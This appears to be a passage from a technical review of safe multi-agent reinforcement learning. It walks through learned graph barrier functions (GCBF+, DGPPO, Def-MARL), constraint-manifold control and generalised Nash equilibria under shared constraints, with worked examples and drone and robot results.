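Choi and colleagues also flew three Crazyflies through two shared waypoints, again with motion capture. The drones finished in 12.95 seconds with a policy trained with the filter and in 25.29 seconds with one trained without it. The second flight took longer because the filter kept one drone away from the others, and it missed its first waypoint. A policy can therefore perform badly when a filter is added after training, as well as when one is removed.

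### Safe commands without a quadratic program

The time needed to solve a quadratic program at every step matters most during training, because training takes so many steps. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the program with a formula. Every eight steps, a learned policy gives each agent a nearby target position, and a fixed controller safely steers the agent towards it.

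The controller adds a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$ to each constraint, which turns the inequality $h \le 0$ into the equation $h + \mu = 0$. (Here a safe robot has a negative $h$, the opposite of the sign convention above.) The slack measures how much room is left before the agent violates the constraint. The states and slacks that satisfy the equations form a surface called the constraint manifold, and an agent that stays on it is safe. The controller projects each proposed command onto the set of commands that move the agent along this surface.

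The slack may only change at a rate that shrinks to zero as the slack does, which slows the agent near an obstacle. If a robot drives straight at a wall, with the slack $\mu$ equal to its remaining distance and the rate equal to $\mu$, an orthogonal projection multiplies its proposed speed by $\mu^2/(1+\mu^2)$. The robot keeps 90% of that speed at a slack of 3, half at 1, and about 1% at 0.1. A quadratic program instead leaves a command unchanged unless it violates the limit.

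Training with this controller ran about 14 times as fast as training with a quadratic program on the same graphics processor. Guo and colleagues estimate that a full training run would take 9.4 hours instead of 136.8.

They also prove that if all agents start on their manifolds, every agent stays safe forever. The proof assumes continuous time and that no agent reaches more limits at once than it has directions of control. A robot on a flat floor can therefore handle two limits at once, and the robot in the corridor only one. The motors must also be able to carry out the required command, which they cannot do in the corridor example. Conflicting constraints therefore remain a problem, because the theorem excludes them by assumption.

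The proof seems to have another gap. The required distance between two agents grows with their closing speed, to allow for braking. How fast a constraint changes therefore depends on the neighbour's current acceleration, but the theorem only assumes that agents observe positions and velocities.

Guo and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments with ground robots and drones, training with three agents. Between 98.6% and 99.9% of agents stayed safe throughout their episodes. The share of episodes with a violation can be up to three times the share of unsafe agents. In the worst environment, which had car-like robots, 1.4% of agents became unsafe, so between 1.4% and 4.3% of episodes had a violation. The researchers attribute the violations to four causes: time steps of finite length, a controller that considers only the three nearest objects, situations with too many active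 limits, and errors in estimating what the neighbours are doing.

When agents headed straight for their goals, the controller alone kept at least 96.9% of them safe, but they often got stuck. In one drone environment, only 43% stayed safe and reached their goals, compared with 94% when the learned policy chose the targets. Safety rates stayed close to 100% when the researchers increased the number of agents or obstacles up to 21 on a map of the same size. They did not test the method on real robots, and they consider it less suitable for tasks where agents have to touch things, such as carrying objects.

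## Barrier functions learned from data

The filters described so far rely on barrier functions that engineers wrote by hand or computed for one pair of vehicles at a time. Both approaches are difficult when a robot has many neighbours, weak brakes and short-range sensors.

A delivery robot that drives at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² at most needs 2 m to stop. If it is 1 m from a wall, a crash is inevitable, but if the barrier function is the distance to the wall, its value is 1 and the state counts as safe. For one robot and one wall, an engineer can fix this by subtracting the braking distance. It is much harder to write a formula for a drone that has to tilt before it can change direction while ten others move around it. If the barrier function depends on the neighbours a robot can sense, its value may also jump whenever one comes into range, and the usual safety argument assumes that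 the value changes smoothly.

Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to act as barrier functions, usually together with a policy that keeps each agent inside the safe set.

### Three conditions for a barrier network

A barrier function $h$ should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and it should not fall too fast while the agents move. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, combine these conditions into a loss, a number that training pushes towards zero:

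$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{barrier}} = \sum_{\text{safe}} [\gamma - h]^+ + \sum_{\text{unsafe}} [\gamma + h]^+ + \eta \sum_{\text{all}} [\gamma - \dot h - \alpha h]^+$$

The sums run over sampled states, and $[x]^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes when all the agents follow their policies. The experiments used a margin $\gamma$ of 0.02, a weight $\eta$ of 0.2 and $\alpha = 1$.

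A safe state where the network outputs 0.5 adds nothing to the loss. A safe state with an output of −0.1 adds 0.12, and a collision with an output of 0.3 adds 0.32. If $h$ falls from 0.30 to 0.27 in 0.03 s, it falls at 1 per second, but the third condition allows only 0.30 per second. The excess is 0.70. Adding the margin of 0.02 gives 0.72, and multiplying by the weight of 0.2 gives 0.144, which is added to the loss.

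The third term depends on both the policy and the barrier network, so training can reduce it by changing $h$ or by making the agents move more carefully. It also depends on the neighbours' actions, so training updates their policies too, and each agent learns to move in ways that keep its neighbours safe. This requires centralised training with decentralised execution.

### From neural certificates to graphs

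In 2021, Zengyi Qin and colleagues introduced decentralised neural barrier certificates, which apply conditions of this kind to teams. Every agent has a copy of the same barrier network and the same policy, and both use only what the agent observes nearby. Garg and colleagues explain that the networks treat the neighbours as an unordered set of points, so the order in which an agent lists them does not matter. If a command violates the third condition during operation, the agent immediately corrects its policy by gradient descent, which requires it to know its neighbours' commands. The survey reports that learned barriers of this type, trained with a few tens of agents, have worked in teams of thousands.

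The certificates do not distinguish other agents from obstacles. An agent is too cautious if it treats a moving neighbour as an obstacle, and may crash if it expects an obstacle to cooperate. The certificates also do not account for how the barrier value changes when neighbours come and go. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023) instead represents each agent's surroundings as a graph. GCBF+ is the improved version of this method.

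In GCBF+, the nodes are the agents and the points where their laser beams hit obstacles. As in SS-MARL, the network adds up information from the neighbours with learned weights. If a neighbour's weight shrinks smoothly to zero towards the edge of the sensing range, the barrier function $h$ does not jump when the neighbour leaves. Zhang and colleagues did not enforce this, but the trained network's weights did approach zero near the edge.

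They also prove that a single barrier function of this form can keep a team of any size safe if it satisfies the conditions in every state. Only a limited number of agents can fit within one agent's sensing range without colliding, so any local situation an agent meets in a team of 1,000 could also arise in a smaller, equally crowded team.

GCBF+ also labels states differently. Earlier methods trained $h$ to be positive in collision-free states, sometimes with a fixed margin. This is impossible for the robot about to hit the wall, because no valid barrier function is positive in a state from which a crash is inevitable. GCBF+ instead simulates the current policy for 32 more steps (one step for agents that can change their velocity instantly). It labels a state as safe if the agent stays safe for all of those steps, and as unsafe if the agent is already in a collision. States that are collision-free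 now but lead to a collision later get no label. In one environment, looking only four steps ahead clearly reduced safety. With 64 steps, no agent collided, but 2% did not reach their goals.

The 2023 method also trained the policy to stay close to a nominal controller, which simply heads for the goal and ignores safety. When this controller headed toward an obstacle, the policy could not both stay close to it and stay safe, so the loss could not reach zero. GCBF+ instead trains the policy to copy the output of a safety filter, which corrects the nominal controller using the current barrier network. Gadipudi and colleagues later used the same idea with a hand-designed barrier function.

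### GCBF+ with up to 1,024 agents

Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF+ with eight agents and eight obstacles and tested it in five simulated environments, using 32 starting layouts for each of three training seeds. They compared it with the 2023 method, InforMARL (the graph-based method that penalises collisions in the reward), hand-made barrier filters and model predictive control. In model predictive control, each agent repeatedly plans a short trajectory, here assuming that its neighbours keep their current velocity.

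The hand-made filters were difficult to tune. With $\alpha = 0.1$ they kept agents about as safe as GCBF+ did, but many agents never reached their goals. With $\alpha = 1$ the filters often called for more than the motors could deliver, and the agents were less safe. A central filter for the whole team took too long to compute with more than 32 agents.

An agent counted as successful if it reached its goal without colliding. In complex environments with nonlinear dynamics, the 2023 method had a success rate below 10%, while GCBF+ had a rate above 55%. In a test with 128 obstacles, GCBF+ had a success rate above 98% with both 256 and 1,024 agents. With 1,024 agents, that still means up to about 20 agents per run may have collided or missed their goals.

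The obstacle tests were also not very crowded. The flat environment had twice as many agents per unit of area as in training, but the three-dimensional one had only about half as many per unit of volume. A separate test without obstacles put up to 1,024 agents into a fixed space, reaching 32 times the training density in two of the environments. GCBF+ remained the safest method as density increased, but the share of agents that reached their goals fell faster than with InforMARL or model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the nominal controller, which cannot resolve deadlocks.

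They also flew Crazyflie drones. In one experiment, eight drones swapped positions. In others, drones avoided moving obstacles or docked on a moving target.

### A barrier function without a model

GCBF+ needs equations of motion and a nominal controller that can already reach the goals. Both may be missing when robots push a package together, because contact is hard to model and no simple controller solves the task. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) presents DGPPO, which learns the barrier function and the policy together, without equations of motion or a nominal controller.

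DGPPO uses a function $g$ that is positive when an agent is unsafe, such as the required distance minus the actual distance to the nearest neighbour. (Positive values now mean danger, the opposite of the convention in GCBF+.) For a fixed policy, the constraint value of a state $x_0$ is the worst value of $g$ that the agent will ever meet from there:

$$V(x_0) = \max_{k \ge 0} g(x_k) .$$

If a robot's values of $g$ over the next four steps are −0.4, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, and $g$ then stays at −0.2, the constraint value $V$ is the maximum, −0.1. It stays at −0.1 until the robot has passed the closest point, then falls to −0.2. $V$ never rises while the agents follow this policy, because the maximum over a later part of the run cannot exceed the maximum over all of it. If $V$ is zero or less, the policy is safe from then on, and $V$ stays at zero or less. Zhang and colleagues prove that this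 makes $V$ a valid barrier function for discrete time steps.

A network can learn $V$ from runs in a simulator, much as a critic learns future reward, so the algorithm doesn't need the equations of motion. The policy may then change, as long as each action satisfies

$$V(x_{k+1}) \le (1-a)\,V(x_k), \qquad a = 0.3 .$$

If $V$ is −0.10, it may rise to at most −0.07 in the next step. An action that takes it to −0.02 exceeds the limit by 0.05. The algorithm ignores the reward for this action and penalizes it by the excess times a weight. The weight starts at 1 and doubles halfway through training and again three quarters of the way through. Actions within the limit are rated by their reward advantage, as in MAPPO. Because each action is judged separately, the policy can still learn from the rest of an episode when one action exceeds the limit.

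Policies explore by choosing actions at random, but the proof for $V$ applies to a policy without randomness. DGPPO therefore runs every policy twice, once with random choices to improve it and once without them to estimate $V$. This doubles the amount of simulator data. In experiments, estimating $V$ from the random runs instead made both safety and task performance worse.

The researchers tested DGPPO on seven tasks in three simulators, mostly with three agents, and on one task also with five and seven. The baselines were InforMARL with several penalty weights and MAPPO-Lagrangian with several settings for its multiplier. DGPPO used the same settings throughout and kept the share of safe agents close to 100% on every task. It also had the best task performance among methods with similar safety. The baselines usually achieved either safety or good performance but not both, and their best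 settings changed from task to task. In a package-pushing task, the safety rate fell by about 15% when the researchers replaced the learned barrier function with the plain distance function.

The extension to teams assumes that an agent can work out its constraint value from its own observations, which may be impossible when a pillar hides an approaching robot. DGPPO often broke the separation limit in Choi and colleagues' later test with eight simulated drones. Zhang and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation.

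### The epigraph form

Lagrangian methods work badly in practice when no violations are allowed, although in theory they should also find the best policy in that case. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the budget is zero, the cost can never be below it, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. A large multiplier produces large gradients, which make training unstable.

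Their method, Def-MARL, uses a different reformulation. Let $J(\pi)$ be the task cost of a policy, such as the total distance of the robots from their goals, which the team wants to keep low. Let $h(\pi)$ be the worst safety value in a run, with positive values meaning danger. The original problem is

$$\min_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\pi) \le 0 .$$

Now introduce a number $z$ that must be at least as large as the task cost, and minimise $z$ instead:

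$$\min_{\pi,\,z} z \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\pi) \le 0, \quad J(\pi) \le z .$$

This has the same solution, because at the optimum $z$ equals the task cost. Both conditions hold exactly when the larger of $h(\pi)$ and $J(\pi) - z$ is at most zero. The problem therefore becomes

$$\min_z z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_\pi \max\{h(\pi),\; J(\pi) - z\} \le 0 .$$

The inner minimisation over policies has no constraints, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle it. The outer problem is a search for a single number. The name comes from the epigraph of a function, the set of points on or above its graph.

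Suppose the delivery robots can choose between three joint policies. The last three columns of the table give the larger of $h$ and $J - z$ for different values of $z$.

| Policy | $J$ | $h$ | $z = 5$ | $z = 6$ | $z = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 4 | 0.2 | **0.2** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Give way | 6 | −0.1 | 1 | **0** | −0.1 |
| Wait by the wall | 9 | −0.5 | 4 | 3 | **−0.5** |

The bold entries mark the policy with the lowest value in each column. With $z = 5$, even the lowest value is positive, so no safe policy has a task cost of 5 or less. With $z = 6$, the lowest value is zero, and the solution is to give way. With $z = 20$, every policy is well within the cost limit, so only safety affects the choice and the search picks the most cautious policy. Because $z$ is subtracted from the task cost and multiplies nothing, a large $z$ does not inflate the gradients as a large multiplier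 does.

During training, the algorithm draws $z$ at random and gives it to the policy as an extra input, so one network learns behaviour ranging from reckless to timid. After each step, the algorithm subtracts that step's task cost from $z$. If $z$ is 6 and the next step has a task cost of 0.5, the limit for the rest of the run is 5.5.

### How each agent finds its own $z$

In operation, the agents need the smallest $z$ that permits a safe policy. The formula contains the task cost of the whole team, which no single agent can calculate from its own observations. Zhang and colleagues prove that the agents can do without it. Each agent $i$ has a network that predicts, from its own observations, the worst safety value $V^h_i$ it will meet if the team follows the policy for a given $z$. The agent solves

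$$z_i = \min z' \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^h_i(o_i;\, \pi(\cdot, z')) \le 0,$$

and the team then uses $z = \max_i z_i$. A lower $z$ makes the policy pursue the task harder, so the lowest safe value also gives the best safe performance. The proof assumes that different values of $z$ never lead to the same cost.

If the three robots calculate 6, 6.5 and 9, all of them should use 9, because the third robot can only be safe if the others are that cautious too. Agents that are out of contact need not use the same number, since they do not affect each other's safety values. Standard methods can find $z_i$ quickly by searching along a line.

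In their experiments, however, the researchers left out the exchange of values, and each agent used its own $z_i$. This made little difference to the results in six tasks with three agents, where 97.9% to 99.0% of agents stayed safe without the exchange and 96.9% to 99.0% with it. But without the exchange, the theoretical guarantee of the best safe policy may no longer hold.

The prediction $V^h_i$ can be wrong, so the agents also require it to lie below zero by some buffer. This buffer has a large influence on safety, as a task in which three agents form a line demonstrates:

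| Buffer | Agents that stayed safe | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 (used in the other experiments) | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 0.127 |

Without a buffer, 6.6% of agents became unsafe, although the method is meant to prevent all violations. With the largest buffer, there were no violations in the test, and the task cost rose by about a quarter.

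### Def-MARL in simulation and in 41 drone flights

The simulations covered six navigation tasks and two tasks with running robots, with three training seeds and 32 starting conditions each. The baselines were again InforMARL and MAPPO-Lagrangian with various weights. Def-MARL matched the safety of the most cautious baselines and performed the tasks much better, using the same settings throughout. In a corridor task, the baselines with small weights left one agent behind, and those with large weights abandoned the goals.

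Training worked with up to 16 agents, but with more the graphics processor ran out of memory. The researchers also ran a policy trained with eight agents in larger teams, keeping the space per agent the same. The share of agents that stayed safe was 99.8% in teams of 32, 99.6% in teams of 128 and 99.5% in teams of 512. In a team of 512, however, 0.5% is two or three unsafe agents per run, so a typical run may well break a rule that forbids all violations.

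The drone experiments compared Def-MARL with two versions of model predictive control, which, unlike Def-MARL, needs a model of how the drones move. One version planned centrally for the whole team, and in the other, each drone planned for itself. In the first task, a group of Crazyflies had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals on the other side. In the second, two drones had to keep a third in view while it flew a figure of eight among obstacles, without coming too close to it. The table gives the share of corridor flights that succeeded and the share of viewing flights in which all the drones stayed safe.

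| Task | Starting conditions | Def-MARL | Central planner | Separate planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 3 drones | 16 | 100% | 0% (87.5% with assigned goals) | 62.5% (with assigned goals) |
| Corridor, 7 drones | 9 | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Viewing, 2 drones | 16 | 100% | 100% | 43.75% |

The central planner failed in the corridor because only the drone nearest to the goals tried to reach them. This was a coordination problem, and assigning a goal to each drone removed most of the failures. The separate planners, however, had safety violations, in which drones entered each other's safety radius without touching. In the viewing task, the target was out of sight for an average of 86 time steps with Def-MARL, 206 with the central planner and 251 with the separate planners.

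All 41 flights with Def-MARL were safe. If they are treated as independent samples of a single failure rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 7%. For the 16 flights with three drones in the corridor alone, it is 17%. Zhang and colleagues did not fly any of the other learning methods, so the flights don't show whether the epigraph form was the reason they were safe. The method also does not account for sensor noise, disturbances or communication delays.

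### "Zero violation" with a violation rate of 3.3%

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, claim that their method consistently achieves zero violations. It first trains a MAPPO policy without safety constraints and then freezes it. A graph network learns a barrier function and a correction $u_{\text{gcbf}}$, which the agent adds to the frozen policy's command:

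$$u = u_{\text{ref}} + \lambda\, u_{\text{gcbf}} .$$

The correction is trained to imitate a barrier filter, so agents do not have to solve an optimisation problem in operation. However, the method does not check the corrected action before the agent carries it out, and that check is what makes a filter reliable.

The researchers tested the method in simulation on a task where agents must spread out over an equal number of landmarks without colliding or approaching the edge of the area. The paper does not state how many agents they used.

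| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no limit) | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| Barrier network | 3.3% | 82.9% |

The barrier network removed about 90% of MAPPO's violations and kept most of its performance, but MACPO, which limits only an average, had a lower violation rate. It is unclear what this rate measures, because the paper defines it as one minus the share of landmarks covered, which would give 17.1% for the barrier network. The paper also claims that the method prevents irreversible risks during exploration, but the frozen policy comes from ordinary MAPPO training, in which agents can collide freely.

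### What a proof would require

A network with zero training loss satisfies the three conditions at the sampled states, with a margin of 0.02 in the GCBF+ loss. Suppose that the quantities in the conditions never change by more than the largest change in any coordinate of the state. The conditions then also hold within 0.02 of each sample, so covering a range of 1 in one coordinate takes 25 samples. On a flat floor, a robot's position and velocity relative to one neighbour have four coordinates, so covering the same range in each takes $25^4$, or about 390,000, samples. With three neighbours there are 12 coordinates, and the number rises to about $6 \times 10^{16}$. Real networks can change much faster than this example assumes, which requires even more samples.

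No training run can sample that densely, so a guarantee has to come from a mathematical analysis of the networks. It would have to establish the following:

- The barrier function is negative in every unsafe state.
- In every state where all agents have a non-negative barrier value, the commands of the learned policies satisfy the third condition.
- The model of motion used in the proof is accurate enough for the real machines.

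The second point is the hardest for teams. An agent's barrier value depends on its neighbours' commands, which depend on what their own neighbours are doing, so the analysis must include several copies of the policy network as well as the barrier network.

Garg and colleagues note that checking properties of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In practice, they consider it generally intractable for networks with more than a few hundred neurons. The barrier network in GCBF+ has about 2,000, and it applies most of them again for every neighbour. Engineers have verified learned barrier functions for single systems, but their 2023 survey found that no one had yet applied the verification tools to teams, and that the tools could not handle graph networks.

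The later papers do not claim to have closed this gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the DGPPO conditions are hard to satisfy in all states through learning, and that the guarantee for Def-MARL does not hold when training is inexact. DGPPO also works without equations of motion, which a verifier would need.

The theorems about teams of any size still leave much to verify. DGPPO's theorem applies only if the barrier function satisfies its condition for every arrangement of as many agents as fit into a circle whose radius is slightly more than twice the sensing radius. With the agent size and sensing range from the laser-scanner tasks, that is more than 300 agents, whereas the researchers trained with three to seven.

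Verifying small parts of a system and combining the results would be easier than verifying the whole system at once. Garg and colleagues describe work that proves a large system stable from certificates for its individual agents, and work that derives collision avoidance for a team by analyzing each pair separately. The pairwise argument depends on the agents being sparse, because it does not cover conflicts among three or more. In the densest flat GCBF+ tests, agents started with an average of about 12 others within sensing range.

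## Agents with conflicting goals: equilibria under shared constraints

The methods described so far assume all the agents cooperate. Even the drones with separate destinations all ran policies from the same training run. If each delivery robot belongs to a different company, usually no joint policy is best for everyone, and each robot's safe choices still depend on what the others do.

The usual goal in this situation is a generalised Nash equilibrium. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of joint policies that satisfy all the constraints, $J^i$ the expected total reward of agent $i$, and $\pi^{-i}$ the policies of all the other agents. A joint policy $\pi_*$ in $\mathcal{F}$ is a generalised Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi^i$ with $(\pi^i, \pi_*^{-i}) \in \mathcal{F}$,

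$$J^i(\pi^i, \pi_*^{-i}) \le J^i(\pi_*) .$$

In words, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy to one that is still safe given what the others are doing. Without constraints, $\mathcal{F}$ contains every joint policy, and the definition reduces to that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

### Two cars at a one-lane bridge

Suppose two cars arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and each can go or wait. The first to cross gets a reward of 3 and the second gets 2. If both wait, they get nothing. The constraint forbids both from going at the same time. Each cell of the table gives car 1's reward and then car 2's.

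| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 goes | forbidden | 3, 2 |
| Car 1 waits | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

If car 1 goes and car 2 waits, car 1 gets 3 and would get 0 if it waited too. Car 2 would get more by going first, but the constraint forbids it from going while car 1 is going. Neither car can do better by switching to another allowed action, so this is a generalised Nash equilibrium. The reverse order is also an equilibrium, for the same reason. Both cars waiting is safe but not an equilibrium, because either car could gain 3 by going.

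Suppose the cars come from different manufacturers, and each has learned a safe equilibrium in which it goes first. Both go, and they crash. The definition of equilibrium does not rule this out, because it considers changing only one policy at a time while the others stay fixed. Constraints therefore keep the cars safe only if the cars also follow the same equilibrium.

A limit on the average cost adds equilibria, some of them poor. Suppose the cars may crash in at most 1% of meetings, and both earn nothing when they crash. If each car independently goes with a probability of 10%, they crash 1% of the time. This is also an equilibrium, because while one car stays at 10%, the other would break the limit by going more often and lower its own reward by going less often. But both cars wait 81% of the time, and each earns only 0.45 on average.

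As with the two robots in the narrow gap, a shared convention, such as priority for traffic from the north, solves the problem. Without one, a car can still avoid a crash by going only when the other is certain to wait, but if both cars do this, neither ever crosses.

### Potential games

Finding an equilibrium can also be hard. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) notes that computing even an approximate one is PPAD-hard in ordinary games without constraints, which puts it among problems for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm. Much of the theory therefore concerns potential games, in which a single function $\Phi$ tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever agent $i$ switches from one policy to another while the others stay the same, its own reward changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$:

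$$J^i(\tilde\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) - J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) = \Phi(\tilde\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) - \Phi(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) .$$

The bridge is a potential game. Let $\Phi$ be 0 if both cars wait and 3 if exactly one goes. A car that sets off while the other waits gains 3, and $\Phi$ rises by the same amount. Cooperative teams are a special case in which $\Phi$ is the team reward, but potential games can also describe drivers who compete for the same roads. A race, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, generally has no potential function.

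In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) add limits on expected cost to these games. They prove that a joint policy that maximises $\Phi$ within the limits is a Nash equilibrium. However, the agents usually don't know $\Phi$, and the shared limits make the maximisation intractable for large teams.

Subtracting a weighted cost from each agent's reward, as MAPPO-Lagrangian does, looks like an easy way out, because it removes the constraints and leaves an ordinary potential game. Alatur and colleagues show with a small example that this can fail. Two agents each choose action 1 or 2 and share a reward:

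- If both choose 1, they get 3.
- If they choose different actions, they get 2.
- If both choose 2, they get 4 and incur a cost of 1.

The expected cost may be at most 0.5. If the penalty per unit of cost is below 1, the agents do best when both choose 2, which breaks the limit. If it is above 1, they do best when both choose 1, which leaves the allowed cost unused. At exactly 1, these two outcomes are equally good, and the method can return the unsafe one.

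A central controller, acting as a single agent, could solve this by tossing one coin and having both agents choose 1 or both choose 2, for an average reward of 3.5 at a cost of exactly 0.5. If the agents choose independently, the best they can do within the limit is to each choose 2 with a probability of about 71%, for an average reward of 3.09. In mathematical terms, strong duality holds for single-agent problems with expected-cost limits but not, in general, for several agents with separate policies.

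This example shows that a well-chosen Lagrange multiplier is not enough to guarantee a safe policy. The agents share a reward, so the problem also affects cooperative teams. The example doesn't show that Lagrangian methods fail on any particular benchmark, and Alatur and colleagues mention earlier papers that report good results with them.

The paper's own algorithm, CA-CMPG, starts from a joint policy that meets the limits. In each round, every agent calculates how much it could gain by changing its policy within the limits while the others keep theirs. Only the agent with the largest gain then changes its policy. The algorithm stops when no agent can gain more than a small tolerance. It must eventually stop because each change raises $\Phi$ by the amount the agent gains, and $\Phi$ has a maximum. At the bridge, if both cars start by waiting, each could gain 3 by going. The algorithm breaks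 the tie arbitrarily and lets one car go. The other car then has no permitted way to improve. The cars reach the same equilibrium because they take part in the same calculation.

If the agents don't know the rewards and the dynamics, they must estimate them from samples. With a simulator that they can query for any state and action, the proven bound on the number of samples grows as

$$\frac{H^8}{\varepsilon^3 \zeta^2},$$

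where $H$ is the episode length, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $\zeta$ measures the slack in the constraints. If they have no such simulator and must also stay within the limits while they explore, the bound grows as $H^{10}/(\varepsilon^5 c^2)$, where $c$ is at most $\zeta$. Halving the tolerance multiplies the first bound by 8 and the second by 32, apart from logarithmic factors. Both results apply only to problems with finitely many states and actions.

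CA-CMPG requires agents to take turns, which competing companies may not want to arrange. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) presents an algorithm that does not need a coordinator. Each agent observes only the shared state and its own actions and rewards. Under some technical conditions on the constraints, the agents still converge to an approximate equilibrium. However, they must all run the same kind of algorithm during learning, so this doesn't help two cars that were trained separately and meet for the first time.

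### Keeping a way back to safety

The limits in this theory apply to average costs. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) instead requires $h(x_t) \ge 0$ at every time step, where $x_t$ is the state and $h$ is negative in unsafe states.

As with the robot that is too close to a wall to brake, a state can satisfy $h(x) \ge 0$ although a violation is already inevitable. Pursuing reward there is pointless, so the agents need to know from which states they can stay safe for ever. Suppose that they all follow a joint safety policy $\pi_h$, whose only purpose is to avoid violations. The safety value of a state $x$ is

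$$V_h(x) = \inf_{t \ge 0}\; \gamma_h^{\,t+1}\, h(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x,$$

which is the lowest discounted value of $h$ along the run, a counterpart to the constraint value in DGPPO. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$, if $h$ takes the values 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4 and then stays at −0.4, the discounted values are 0.45, 0.16, −0.29 and so on towards zero. The safety value is −0.29, so the state is unsafe under this policy. The states with a value of at least zero form a controlled invariant set: once inside, the agents can stay inside by following the safety policy.

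This formula has a drawback when a neural network has to learn it. If $h$ never becomes negative, the discount shrinks its later values towards zero, so the lowest value is exactly zero. Every permanently safe state therefore lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a tiny error in the network's estimate can misclassify it. Earlier work commonly includes a term, $(1-\gamma_h)h(x)$, that gives a positive value to states that stay well away from danger. Li and Azizan leave it out, but note that their method also works with such alternatives.

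Each agent has a safety policy and a task policy. One round of the algorithm works as follows:

1. It calculates the safety value of every state under the current joint safety policy.
2. The agents improve their safety policies one at a time, in random order. Each picks the action that leads to the highest safety value, given the latest choices of the others. The first two steps may repeat several times.
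3. The algorithm recalculates the safety values and updates the controlled invariant set.
4. Outside this set, every agent's task policy copies its safety policy.
5. Inside the set, the agents improve their task policies one at a time, again in random order. Each picks the action with the highest expected reward among those that, combined with the others' current actions, lead to another state in the set.

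Because the agents update one at a time, the number of actions to compare grows only in proportion to the size of the team.

If the two cars share their total reward and start with a safety policy of waiting, the random order in step 5 decides who crosses first. Suppose car 1 updates first. Car 2 is still waiting, so car 1 is allowed to go, and does. Car 2 must then wait. Another training run could produce the opposite order. Pairing car 1 from the first run with car 2 from the second brings back the crash, because both cars go.

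### What the convergence proof covers

Li and Azizan prove that the algorithm converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium. The safety values never fall between rounds, so the set of states known to be safe never shrinks. Actions permitted earlier therefore remain permitted, and every agent always has at least one safe choice. On a fixed safe set, the task reward never falls either, so the safety values and the reward both eventually settle.

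The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, exact calculation of all values, and policies with access to the full state. Li and Azizan wrote in the first version of their paper that the results extend to compact spaces, which would include the continuous commands of real robots, but in the revised version they claim the results only for finite spaces. The theorem covers deterministic dynamics, and they describe how to extend it to random dynamics by requiring safety in every possible outcome.

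The guarantee is also limited because the agents may settle on a safe set that is too small. Suppose two robots are carrying a package towards a pillar. They are safe only if both brake together. If only one brakes, the package falls, which is also a violation and happens sooner than hitting the pillar. So if both safety policies currently drive on, neither robot can improve the outcome by changing only its own policy, and the algorithm treats the state as unsafe even though braking together would be safe.

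The same applies to reward. In Alatur and colleagues' example, if we ignore the cost, two agents get a reward of 3 when both choose action 1 and 4 when both choose action 2. But if both are choosing action 1, neither will switch alone, because that would lower the reward to 2. Li and Azizan call such a result person-by-person optimal. The equilibrium in their title is of this kind, since all their agents share one reward. Among the earlier theoretical results they list, the only explicitly competitive one is an algorithm by Dongsheng Ding and colleagues for two players with opposed rewards.

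### Tests on the joints of one robot

For continuous problems, Li and Azizan replace the exact calculations with neural networks in MADAC (multi-agent dual actor-critic). The agents can no longer list their safe actions, so each uses a Lagrange multiplier to penalise actions with a negative safety value. Each agent applies the same multiplier to every state in the safe set, which suits state-wise limits poorly. Li and Azizan acknowledge that MADAC does not generally keep the exact method's strict guarantees.

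They tested it on three simulated MuJoCo robots whose joints they divided among two to four agents:

| Robot | Agents | State-wise limits |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 with three joints each, or 3 with two | Torso tilt between −0.3 and 0.3 rad, speed at most 2.5 |
| Walker2D | 2 with three joints each, or 3 with two | Torso height between 1.0 and 1.8, speed at most 1.5 |
| Ant | 2 with four joints each, or 4 with two | Torso height between 0.2 and 1.0, cosine of the tilt at least −0.7, no collisions with the walls |

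As in Gu and colleagues' MuJoCo tasks, the agents are parts of one body, so these tests are all cooperative and cannot show how the method handles conflicting goals. Most of the limits are on speed and posture. The limit on Ant's tilt is loose, because a cosine of −0.7 allows it to tilt about 134 degrees, well past lying on its side.

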